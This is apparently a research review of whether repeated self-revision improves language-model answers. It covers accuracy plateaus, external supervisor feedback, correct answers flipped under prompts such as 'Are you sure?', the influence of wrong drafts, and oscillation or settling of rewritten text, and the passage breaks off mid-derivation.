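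Other experiments suggest that blind spots are only part of the problem. On the multiple-choice questions, the models that Tao and colleagues tested changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors. On the film ratings, this ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. The team then told the models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 33%, while Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. Random guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%, so knowing that an answer was wrong was not enough for the weaker models.

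A more fundamental explanation, from Tao and colleagues, is that revision without feedback adds no new information. The model produced the first draft from the question and some randomness, so the draft can't contain any facts about the answer that the model didn't already have. They conclude that revising alone can't reduce uncertainty about the right answer.

This argument is sound for missing facts but too strong for reasoning. A person who multiplies two large numbers on paper can find a mistake by checking the work, without any new information. A second pass gives a model more computation, which can also help without new facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in the paper's own results on questions about the order of events, scoring 54.8% after revising and 53.0% after answering afresh. The difference is small but statistically significant, although the paper's text reports no significant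 gains. Without new information, a plateau is therefore likely on questions of knowledge or taste, but not guaranteed on problems that the model can check.

Models may also reason less in later rounds. In RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer. In an example from the third turn, the model mostly confirmed that its earlier solution was consistent instead of looking for another approach. The shorter reasoning could be a cause of the plateau or a result of it, since a model that finds no errors has little to work out.

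Another explanation is the error depth hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence for it in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* is weak. In a single revision, DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%), GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Because DeepSeek made so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors as calculation slips or deeper mistakes, and no human checked the classifications. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't come from all 30 errors, so the classification probably covers a smaller sample.

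On harder tasks, however, stronger models have tended to benefit more from self-revision. In RefineBench, 9 of the 11 proprietary reasoning models gained from it, compared with 5 of the other 23 models. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter model gained more over three rounds than the 7-billion-parameter one on all four question sets. These are net gains, not correction rates, so they don't directly refute the hypothesis, but they suggest that stronger models are not generally worse at revising. On easy benchmarks, stronger models may have too few errors left for revision to make much difference.

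### Feedback from a supervisor

Later rounds can improve answers much more when the feedback comes from outside. When given a list of the checklist items they had failed, most proprietary models and one open model, DeepSeek-R1, passed over 90% of RefineBench problems by the fourth revision. o3-mini rose from 19.5% to 98.2%, although its score had fallen when it revised alone. The small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%. This feedback is very favourable because it comes from the same checklist used for grading. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the items, the models fixed those well but still struggled with the rest.

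In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026), a supervisor model without access to the answers criticised each step of another model's solution for up to four rounds. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano attempted competition mathematics problems from the 2025 AIME at low reasoning effort, and the same model supervised at high effort. Accuracy was 63.3% after one round, 83.3% after two, and 90.0% after both three and four. Without a supervisor, the model scored 26.7% at either effort setting.

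Most of this gain may not come from supervision. A majority vote over five separate answers from the low-effort model reached 88.9% without any criticism. Voting rarely improves a model that much, so the 26.7% was probably an unusually low starting score. The test also had only 30 problems, so each was worth 3.3 points, and Chen ran each setting only once.

The other results were mixed. On GPQA, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% alone, and 87.9%, 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.9% after one, two, three and four rounds with a supervisor. On the AIME problems, Nemotron 3 Super scored 90.2% alone but between 63.3% and 80.0% with GLM-5.1 as its supervisor. In six of 11 combinations of models and tasks, the best score first appeared in the fourth round, so the gains did not always end early. Outside criticism can make later rounds worthwhile, but it can also make a capable model's answers worse than its first.

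### Curves that cannot fall

Many studies of outside feedback report a cumulative success rate, the share of problems solved by at least one of the first n attempts. Like the success curves of Jiang and colleagues, this rate can't fall, so it can't show whether later revisions make answers worse. It differs from the accuracy of the latest draft, which is what a user gets if the loop always returns its last version.

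*Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) measured cumulative success for an agent that edits and analyses images. A Gemini model planned the steps, software tools carried them out, and a second copy of Gemini compared the result with the instruction. If this checker rejected the result, the planner received the reason and tried again. Cumulative success rose from 62% after the first attempt to 70% after the second, 75% after the third and 79% after the fifth.

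The rise is smaller each time, and each attempt also solves a smaller share of the remaining tasks. The second attempt solved 21% of them (8 of 38 percentage points), the third solved 17% (5 of 30), and the next two averaged about 8% each (4 of 25 combined). This fits the idea that models fix the easier failures first. Dixit also found that later plans often reworded earlier ones without changing the approach.

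The paper's correction rate does not match this curve. Dixit reports that the agent eventually corrected 25% to 33% of the tasks it failed at first. But a rise from 62% to 79% means that it corrected 17 of every 38 such tasks, or about 45%. It is unclear which figure is right without more detail on how each was calculated.

Even a correct cumulative curve does not show that the agent learned from feedback. Suppose an agent ignores all criticism and has a 20% chance of solving each unsolved task on every retry. Starting from 62%, its success rate would rise to 70%, 76%, 81% and 84% over four retries, a curve of much the same shape. Checker errors also accumulate. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad results on each attempt, four retries would add about 7 points to the measured success rate without any real improvement. A fair test would therefore compare revision with the same number of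 independent attempts and grade the results separately from the checker.

Zhang and Kothari tested code repair on 32 programming problems that models had most often failed, stopping each loop at the first success. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of them in the single-attempt test, but with feedback it solved up to 68.8% within ten attempts. Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, continued to solve new problems over many attempts, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini often levelled off after one or two.

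The difference between the models is informative because all four received the same kind of feedback. The size of the improvement is less informative, since problems chosen because models failed them will usually look easier on a second try, and the experiment did not include ten fresh attempts without feedback for comparison. Some failures persisted despite clear feedback. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten programs that were all too slow, and nearly all of them passed 99.56% of the tests.

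### Models trained to revise

Most of the plateaus above come from models that were not specifically trained to revise their own drafts. Developers can train this skill directly, as they did with SCoRe in 2024, and later systems also train the critic. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs, checks them for flaws and is rewarded for fixing those flaws before submission. Its developers first trained a separate verifier to grade proofs, then added a second check for problems the verifier had invented. This approach targets the blind spots and false criticism that limit ordinary self-revision.

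DeepSeekMath-V2 reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, using a large amount of computation per problem. These results show that self-checking can be part of a very strong system, but final scores don't measure how much each round contributed. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a loop adapted from the DeepSeek team's proof-writing method. The loop generates many solutions, has the model grade each one several times, revises the best ones and returns the solution with the highest grade. Such a loop can improve answers through sampling and selection even if revision adds little.

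Model size also seems to matter when a model learns from its own revisions. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model acts as both writer and verifier, exchanging feedback between the two roles over several rounds, and the results become training data. On logic puzzles, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 52.8% with this method, close to the 53.6% it scored when the data was filtered using true answers. The 1-billion-parameter version did worse with this method than with a simpler one without revision. A weak verifier may pass its mistakes on to the next model, a risk that *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes for systems in which one model both writes and judges.

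A model can get better at checking its work and still gain less from revision, because its first answers may improve too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check solutions also improves the solutions it writes. If the first answer contains fewer errors, later rounds have less to fix.

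## Correct answers turned incorrect

Yan and Xu (2023), in *Refining the Responses of LLMs by Themselves*, asked GPT-3.5 to make 24 from the numbers 2, 2, 8 and 8, using each number once. In every round, GPT-3.5 listed the defects of its current answer and then rewrote it. It had a correct answer by the end of the second round but replaced it with an incorrect one in the third. For this run, Yan and Xu had removed a step in which GPT-3.5 compares each new answer with the previous one and stops when the new one is no better. With that step in place, GPT-3.5 ended with (8/2 + 8) × 2, which is correct.

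Comparing only the first and last answers can miss a correct answer that was found and then lost in between. In one run on a puzzle, the loop reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's single attempt at the puzzle was also wrong, so a before-and-after test would probably have suggested that the loop never solved it. This was one run on one of five test questions, so it shows that a loop can lose a right answer but not how often that happens.

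Net accuracy can also hide how many correct answers become incorrect, because corrections offset them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, one round of revision lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 35.0% to 34.5% on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model changed correct answers to incorrect ones on 13.25% of all the questions, and incorrect answers to correct ones on another 12.75%. It therefore lost 38% of the answers it initially had right.

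A model can change many correct answers to incorrect ones even when its accuracy rises. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the same model improved from 11.0% to 13.5% while getting 77% of its correct answers wrong after revision. With accuracy this low, many of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

### Stopping at the known answer

Some early papers on self-correction reported large gains on reasoning tasks. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the gains of two such methods, RCI and Reflexion, to how the revision loop stopped. A program compared each answer with the label, the benchmark's correct answer, and ended the loop if the two matched. A deployed system can't do this, because anyone who already had the label would not need the model's answer.

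Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of self-revision, with and without the correct-answer label. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopped by the label | One round, no label | Two rounds, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
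| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The comparison isolates the gain from knowing when an answer is right, which is large even for a model that can't reason. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. A program that picked an option it hadn't tried at random whenever the label showed its last choice was wrong would fix a quarter of its errors in the first round and half within two. Starting from 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, not far below GPT-3.5's 89.7%.

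Without the label, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell 37.7 points in one round. The model must have changed about half of its correct answers to incorrect ones, or more if it also corrected some wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this benchmark are often relevant to the question, so a prompt that casts doubt on the model's first choice can easily push it to another.

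The other models they tested without the label also lost accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and then recovered to 90.0%. They tested every model except GPT-3.5 on samples of only 200 questions, so GPT-4 Turbo's first drop was seven questions. The losses of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are far too large to be due to chance.

### Losses and gains in newer models

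Some newer models avoid these losses. Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, on the competition problems of MATH, and on StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions take several steps to answer. o3-mini's accuracy rose 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6's rose 0.6 and o4-mini's did not change. The others, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. It is unclear how many models lost accuracy, because the abstract counts "GPT-5 and four others", which would make eight models in all. The models that avoided a loss had an EIR below 0.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 0.2%.

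Liu and Meng then switched to a "verify-first" prompt, which tells the model to check its current answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's EIR fell from 2% to 0%, and its 6.2-point loss became a 0.2-point gain. Models that already turned very few correct answers incorrect barely changed. This is good evidence that the wording of the request caused most of GPT-4o-mini's losses.

A small EIR adds up over repeated rounds. An EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most 2 points in one round. If the rate stayed at 2%, the original loss of 6.2 points would take at least four rounds, even if the model corrected no wrong answers.

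The gain of 0.2 points is less impressive. A prompt telling the model to repeat its answer word for word would also bring the EIR to zero. Liu and Meng likewise conclude that prompts can prevent losses, but that real gains require a higher ECR, which probably takes training.

Their 0.5% boundary is unlikely to apply everywhere, because the EIR a loop can tolerate depends on accuracy and ECR. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a reply of limited length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), before choosing again. One model changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its overall accuracy still rose.

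| Qwen3-4B on 1,000 general-knowledge questions | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of up to 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Reply of up to 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

Both rows used the same model, questions and challenge, so the difference comes from how much room the model had to reason. Longer replies mainly helped the model fix errors and did not help it keep its right answers. The gain probably overstates the value of revision, because Lee took the first answer as a single letter with no working, which made the long reply the model's first chance to reason about the question.

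Rahmani and colleagues instead varied the form of the answer, using two datasets that exist both as open questions and as multiple choice. One has questions about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other has questions that invite popular misconceptions. Harmful changes dominated the later rounds only when the models answered in their own words. With fixed options, the models usually kept even their wrong choices. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia", meaning that the model's probabilities rarely shift enough for another option to overtake the first choice.

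The scoring method may explain part of the contrast. Multiple-choice answers were graded by a simple text match, while open answers were graded by a language model. The wording of an open answer can change in every round, and the grading model may score it differently even if the meaning stays the same.

Multiple-choice questions don't guarantee stable answers either. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell sharply on CommonSenseQA, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed some correct answers to incorrect ones on BBEH. Both tests required the model to write a critique before answering again, whereas Rahmani and colleagues only asked models to review their previous responses. Requiring a critique may matter more than the question format.

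### A request for faults

A request to find faults assumes that there are some. Yan and Xu, for example, first ask GPT-3.5 to list the defects of its answer, with no option of replying that there are none, so it supplies a defect whether or not one exists. They then state as fact that the answer "is not optimal" because of this defect, and ask for a better one. If the answer was already right, GPT-3.5 can comply by changing either the wording or the result, and a new result will usually be wrong.

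*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) separates the effect of claiming that a model made an error from the effect of the rest of the critique. Right answers flipped when the prompt included a claim that the model had previously evaluated the problem incorrectly. Without that claim, a critique of the reasoning flipped no right answers from either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-5.2. Asking only "Are you sure?" flipped 20% of GPT-5.2's right answers, so implied doubt can be enough. The flip rate for each method is based on only 20 right answers per model, and a true rate of 10% would produce no flips in a sample that size about one time in eight.

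A prompt can also make a model revise almost every answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* None of the four other models got worse at the game, so the prompt does not lower scores in general.

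More neutral wording helps only sometimes. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 to verify whether its answer was correct, instead of asking it to report serious problems, accuracy after one round rose from 43.5% to 58.0% on GSM8K but fell from 37.5% to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA. Lee found that telling Qwen3-4B not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. The verify-first prompt that worked with GPT-4o-mini may therefore not work with other models.

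### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Neutral wording can't help much if the model can't tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Huang and colleagues regard this inability as the fundamental problem.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, could find errors in their own answers. Each model decided whether its answer was correct. If it judged the answer wrong, it named the first faulty step and started again from just before that step. On average, the models flagged 68.3% of their wrong answers, but also about a third of their right ones. By the end of the loop, they had turned 10.9% of the initially correct answers incorrect and fixed 6.2% of the initially incorrect ones. At these rates, accuracy falls if it starts above 36%.

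Samanta and colleagues collected nine verdicts on each answer and tried different rules for when to revise, but repeating the check did not solve the problem.

| Rule for revising | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict says "wrong" (single check) | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine says "wrong" | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
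| Most of nine say "wrong" | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine say "wrong" | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A stricter rule keeps more right answers intact but leaves more wrong ones uncorrected. Under every rule, the share of right answers that became wrong was larger than the share of wrong answers that were corrected.

Samanta and colleagues also found that models recognised fewer of their right answers in later rounds. Their judgment did not necessarily get worse, because right answers that are easy to recognise leave the loop early, and the model has already rejected the ones that remain. The loop turned only 2.5% of right answers wrong when the model finally accepted its answer as correct, but 77.4% when the model ran out of attempts.

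A model can be much worse at judging answers than at producing them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight solutions to each of 86 competition mathematics problems and then tried to choose the best. At least one solution was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%, so on 12.8% it chose an incorrect solution despite having written a correct one.

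Making a model more critical can increase the risk that it abandons correct answers. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to do this without a prompt, by adding a vector linked to criticism to the model's internal activations. On one benchmark, this raised the share of flawed solutions that Qwen3-4B caught from 52% to 56%. In a few settings, it also led the model to reject correct solutions, though this effect was small.

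### The pull of a wrong draft

Once an answer has gone wrong, it can bias the next one. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve problems either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions. In the second case, the models had to check each solution step by step, give a verdict and then write their own. The team chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time.

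On selected problems from the 2024 AIME, seeing one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 66.3% to 43.8%. Frontier models were much less affected on the same problems, with GPT-5 losing 0.6 points and Gemini 3 Pro losing none, but GPT-5 lost about 6 points on two of the three other competition sets. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems. GPT-5 and Gemini were also shown drafts from other models, and they might find their own mistakes harder to reject.

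The models' failure to notice the errors is at most part of the explanation. When Cheng and colleagues told the models that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it, accuracy on most benchmarks was still far below that of a fresh attempt.

To see what the models were reusing, the team used the same kind of puzzle as Yan and Xu, making 24 from four numbers. They treated each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and measured the distance between two solutions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions written after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch. The models seem to have kept part of the draft's structure even after a warning.

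These tests all begin with a wrong draft, so they help explain why a correct answer that turns incorrect often stays incorrect, but not why it changes in the first place. A wrong draft lowers the ECR, which lowers the accuracy limit.

Cheng and colleagues also ran an ordinary loop, in which GPT-OSS-20B received its own previous answer, right or wrong, as the draft. Averaged over 16 trajectories, accuracy fell from round to round, while a majority vote over the same model's independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew. Comparing the two results overstates the harm done by the drafts, because voting also gains from combining answers. The fall below the first answer's accuracy is better evidence of harm, since accuracy would have stayed roughly level if the model had ignored its drafts.

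Training can reduce the influence of a wrong draft. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error in a draft and to reuse drafts that it judged correct. When the model was given one wrong draft, its accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it had reached from scratch before training. But it did notably worse than before when the draft was right, so the training also made it more likely to lose a correct answer.

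### Broken answers and unreadable ones

Some apparent breakages involve no change of answer at all. Benchmarks usually rely on a program that looks for the final answer in the model's text. If a revised reply reaches its length limit before stating the answer, the program counts it as wrong. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

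change in accuracy = net gain from changed answers + answers recovered − answers lost

The first part covers only questions where the program could read the answer both before and after revision. The second counts right answers that became readable, and the third counts right answers that became unreadable.

Cut-off replies can change whether revision appears to help or hurt accuracy. Revision seemed to lower accuracy with prompts that often led to cut-off replies, but seemed to raise it for the same models and tasks with repaired prompts. The net gain from changed answers was small in both cases. Chen and colleagues then forced the models to state a final answer in a readable form, using reasoning the models had already written. This removed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change in accuracy and the part due to changed answers.

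The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, accounted for most of the correct answers that revision actually turned incorrect. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer on most tasks. In a smaller test of two much larger models, revision appeared to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from changed answers.

An EIR of 1% or 2% could therefore consist largely of unreadable answers unless the researchers checked for them. This matters for boundaries as low as Liu and Meng's 0.5%. Unreadable answers can't explain the breakages Lee measured, because Lee read each choice directly from the model's probabilities for the four letters, which always gives a readable answer.

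### When breakage is close to zero

Models are least likely to turn a correct answer incorrect when they can easily check it. The figures below, calculated from the counts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, are the shares of correct answers that became incorrect after one round of revision. In SAT problems, the model must set variables to true or false so that every part of a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values.

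| Model | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.1% | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 37.9% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.5% | 8.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 23.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini Pro (versions 2.5 and 3) | 0% | 3.5% | 27.3% |

Ease of checking is probably not the whole explanation, because the prompts also differed. On SAT, the models revised their answers directly, while on the other two benchmarks they first had to write a critique. But even within BBEH, where every task used the critique, revision tended to help more on tasks that two language models had rated as easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

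The last row suggests that stronger models also tend to turn fewer correct answers incorrect. But even Gemini Pro did so with more than a quarter of its correct answers on the hardest benchmark, where its initial accuracy was only 34%.

An EIR near zero can also mean that the model rarely changes its answers. In a test where Qwen3-4B had no room to reason, Lee made it more likely to keep its answers by adding a vector to its internal computations. The share of correct answers it turned incorrect fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it fixed also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

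## Oscillation and settling: whether repeated revision reaches a stable version

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had two small models repeatedly rephrase the sentence "We begin with a prologue", showing each model only its own latest version. Qwen2.5 7B changed "begin" to "start" in the first round, changed it back in the second, and kept alternating. Llama 3.1 8B never returned to the original sentence and instead alternated, from the first round on, between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue".

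Both runs ended in a cycle, returning repeatedly to the same few versions instead of reaching a fixed point, where the answer stops changing (yₜ₊₁ = yₜ). In a cycle of length k, yₜ₊ₖ = yₜ, where k is at least 2 and is the smallest positive number for which this holds.

If the model sees only the latest draft and always gives the same output for the same input, every sequence of drafts must end in a fixed point or a cycle. There are only finitely many texts of limited length, so the model must eventually produce an earlier draft again, and from then on the drafts repeat. We can't infer from this how many rounds it takes, but Geng and colleagues found that it usually took only a few with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token.

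With random sampling, a model may return a draft unchanged in one round and edit it in the next, so one unchanged round doesn't guarantee that the text has settled. Wu and colleagues therefore also define an approximate fixed point, which a trajectory reaches when two consecutive rounds each change less than 2% of the text by edit distance and change the word count by less than 3%.

When revision oscillates between a right and a wrong answer, the final result depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or an even round. If only the wording alternates, either version may be acceptable.

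A small edit to program code can also change the answer. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to find bugs in a program that computed a length as l − k + 1. The model's explanation was an argument for l − k + 1, the formula already in the program, but its edit changed the formula to l − k. In the next round, its explanation was an argument against l − k + 1, but its edit restored it. Some of the two-version cycles in this experiment alternated between code that passed every test and code that failed.

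### Answers that switch between right and wrong

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) gave seven models 3,270 yes/no questions from BoolQ and replied to their answers with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Over ten rounds of this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

A program that picked yes or no at random in every round would change its answer about half the time, and would change it more than six times in ten rounds on only about 17% of questions, compared with 81.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model with a constant chance of switching would have to switch in about three rounds out of four to reach 81.3%. So GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to respond to each challenge by switching its answer, which uncertainty alone would not explain.

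The switching may also have become more frequent as the conversation went on. In a single round, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 62.5%, and 34.0% of its right answers became wrong. These figures imply that it also corrected about half of its wrong answers, so it changed about 39% of all answers, well below three in four. One possible reason is that the model's input includes the whole conversation, so after several changed answers, another change continues the pattern. Hiding the earlier answers would be an easy way to test this guess.

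Llama 3.1 8B changed its answers more readily from the start. In one round, it turned 58.8% of its right answers wrong and, judging from its accuracy figures, corrected about two thirds of its wrong ones. EIR and ECR therefore add up to more than 1, the case where accuracy jumps from one side of its limit to the other. Stronger models were much steadier, with GPT-4o turning 11.3% of its right answers wrong and o1-preview 13.2%.

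Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the Llama models by decoding the most likely answer at each successive layer. This answer changed between layers an average of 14.1% of the time after a challenge, compared with 8.3% when the model first answered. They also replaced "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." In Llama 3 8B, confidence in the right answer changed from layer to layer in nearly the same way with both prompts. This is consistent with the idea that the model processes "Are you sure?" as a denial. The evidence would be stronger if a neutral follow-up produced a clearly different pattern, since all prompts about the same question may produce somewhat similar patterns.

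The team also deleted parts of the input to see which most influenced the final answer. The challenge tended to have more influence than the original question when the model changed a right answer to a wrong one, and less when it kept the right answer. They report that repeating the question after the challenge reduces these failures, as does fine-tuning on fewer than ten examples.

Neutral wording helps only sometimes. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that every model tested improved with unbiased wording at temperature zero. Zhang and colleagues also used temperature zero and chose the prompt "Are you sure?" because they considered it fair, but all seven models lost accuracy on BoolQ.

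### Wording that alternates

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the latest version. The new version usually resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In round 7 of one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8, it wrote that the filibuster "acts as a protection to stop" a majority from "overpowering" the minority. In round 9, it returned to the sentence from round 7 with one word added.

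To measure this pattern, Wang and colleagues average the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds before it, then subtract the average from 1:

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) × Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), summed from i = 3 to M

Here Tᵢ is the version after round i, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance divided by text length. On English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86.

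A perfect two-version cycle scores 1, but so does a text that never changes. The score alone therefore can't show that a trajectory is cycling. The distance from the previous draft is also needed, as these made-up examples show:

| Pattern | Distance from the previous draft | Distance from two rounds back | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cycle of two versions | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Slow change in one direction | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
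| Cycle of three versions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For paraphrasing, Wang and colleagues also plotted the distances between all pairs of rounds. Even-numbered versions resembled one another, as did odd-numbered ones, so the models were alternating on average.

The scores on the other tasks are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.86 when told to polish a text, but a text that had almost stopped changing might score the same. Translation scored 0.87 and switching between formal and informal style scored 0.65, but in both tasks the instructions alternated. A text translated from English to Chinese and back will resemble the English version from two steps earlier.

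To explain the paraphrasing cycles, Wang and colleagues measured how predictable each new version was from the old one, and the old one from the new. Both became more predictable over the rounds, until they were about equal. This suggests that the cycles arise when two versions are each the model's preferred rewording of the other, so a model that has to reword the text each time goes back and forth between them.

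The alternation persisted through most attempts to disrupt it. It continued when the team picked one of four prompts at random in each round, though this was a mild test because the prompts asked the model to "paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" or "polish" the text. It also continued when four different models took part in the same loop, so the models seem to favor some of the same wording. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5 made the versions differ more but didn't end the alternation, and even higher temperatures produced nonsense.

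A longer prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure weakened the pattern, lowering the score from 0.80 to 0.67. In another test, the team edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the model saw both the current and previous versions and had to differ from both, it cycled through three versions. The mechanism predicts this, because a model that has to avoid two versions needs a third before it can return to the first.

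### Scientific abstracts that settle

Wu and colleagues found much less oscillation when GPT-5.5 polished scientific abstracts for ten rounds. Every trajectory reached an approximate fixed point at both the default temperature and temperature 0. At temperature 0, every abstract also reached an exact fixed point, after 2.6 rounds on average.

| Abstracts and temperature | Reached an approximate fixed point (average round) | Reached an exact fixed point (average round) | Unchanged in the tenth round |
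|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from 2025, default | 100% (2.42) | 94% (4.66) | 56% |
| 50 from 2025, zero | 100% (1.38) | 100% (2.60) | 92% |
| 15 from 2020, zero | 100% (1.67) | 100% (3.00) | 80% |

The last column shows that some of these exact fixed points were not permanent. At temperature 0, all 50 abstracts from 2025 came back unchanged at least once, yet four changed in the tenth round. That can't happen in a deterministic loop, so some randomness must have remained. Geng and colleagues note that hardware can introduce such variation. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged at some point, but 44% changed in the last round. One unchanged round is therefore weak evidence that a text has settled permanently.

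For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average size of the edits:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first round corresponds to t = 0. The first term shrinks with every round, while the second is a floor that stays the same:

Round 1: 0.0585 + 0.0070 ≈ 0.066

Round 2: 0.0232 + 0.0070 ≈ 0.030

Round 3: 0.0092 + 0.0070 ≈ 0.016

The amount of change above the floor shrinks by 60% each round, because e^(−0.923) is about 0.40. In an abstract of 1,500 characters, the model would change about 98 characters in the first round, 45 in the second and 24 in the third, approaching the floor of about 10 characters a round. If the curve continued forever, 60% of all the editing above the floor would happen in the first round.

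The curve fits the averages closely (R² = 0.990), but the floor is less certain. The average edit in the tenth round was 0.0055, already below the fitted floor of 0.0070, so edits may still have been shrinking when the experiment ended.

A smooth average also doesn't mean each abstract settled smoothly. Suppose 60% of the abstracts still changing stopped altogether after each round, while the others changed as much as before. The average would follow nearly the same curve, but each abstract would abruptly stop changing.

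Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, offer a theory of why edits might shrink in this way. They assume that there is a text x* towards which every revision moves the draft, apart from some random variation. If dₜ is the expected distance from x* after t rounds, then:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ × dₜ + σ

Here ρ is the share of the distance that remains after a round, and σ is the most that randomness adds. Applying this rule t times gives:

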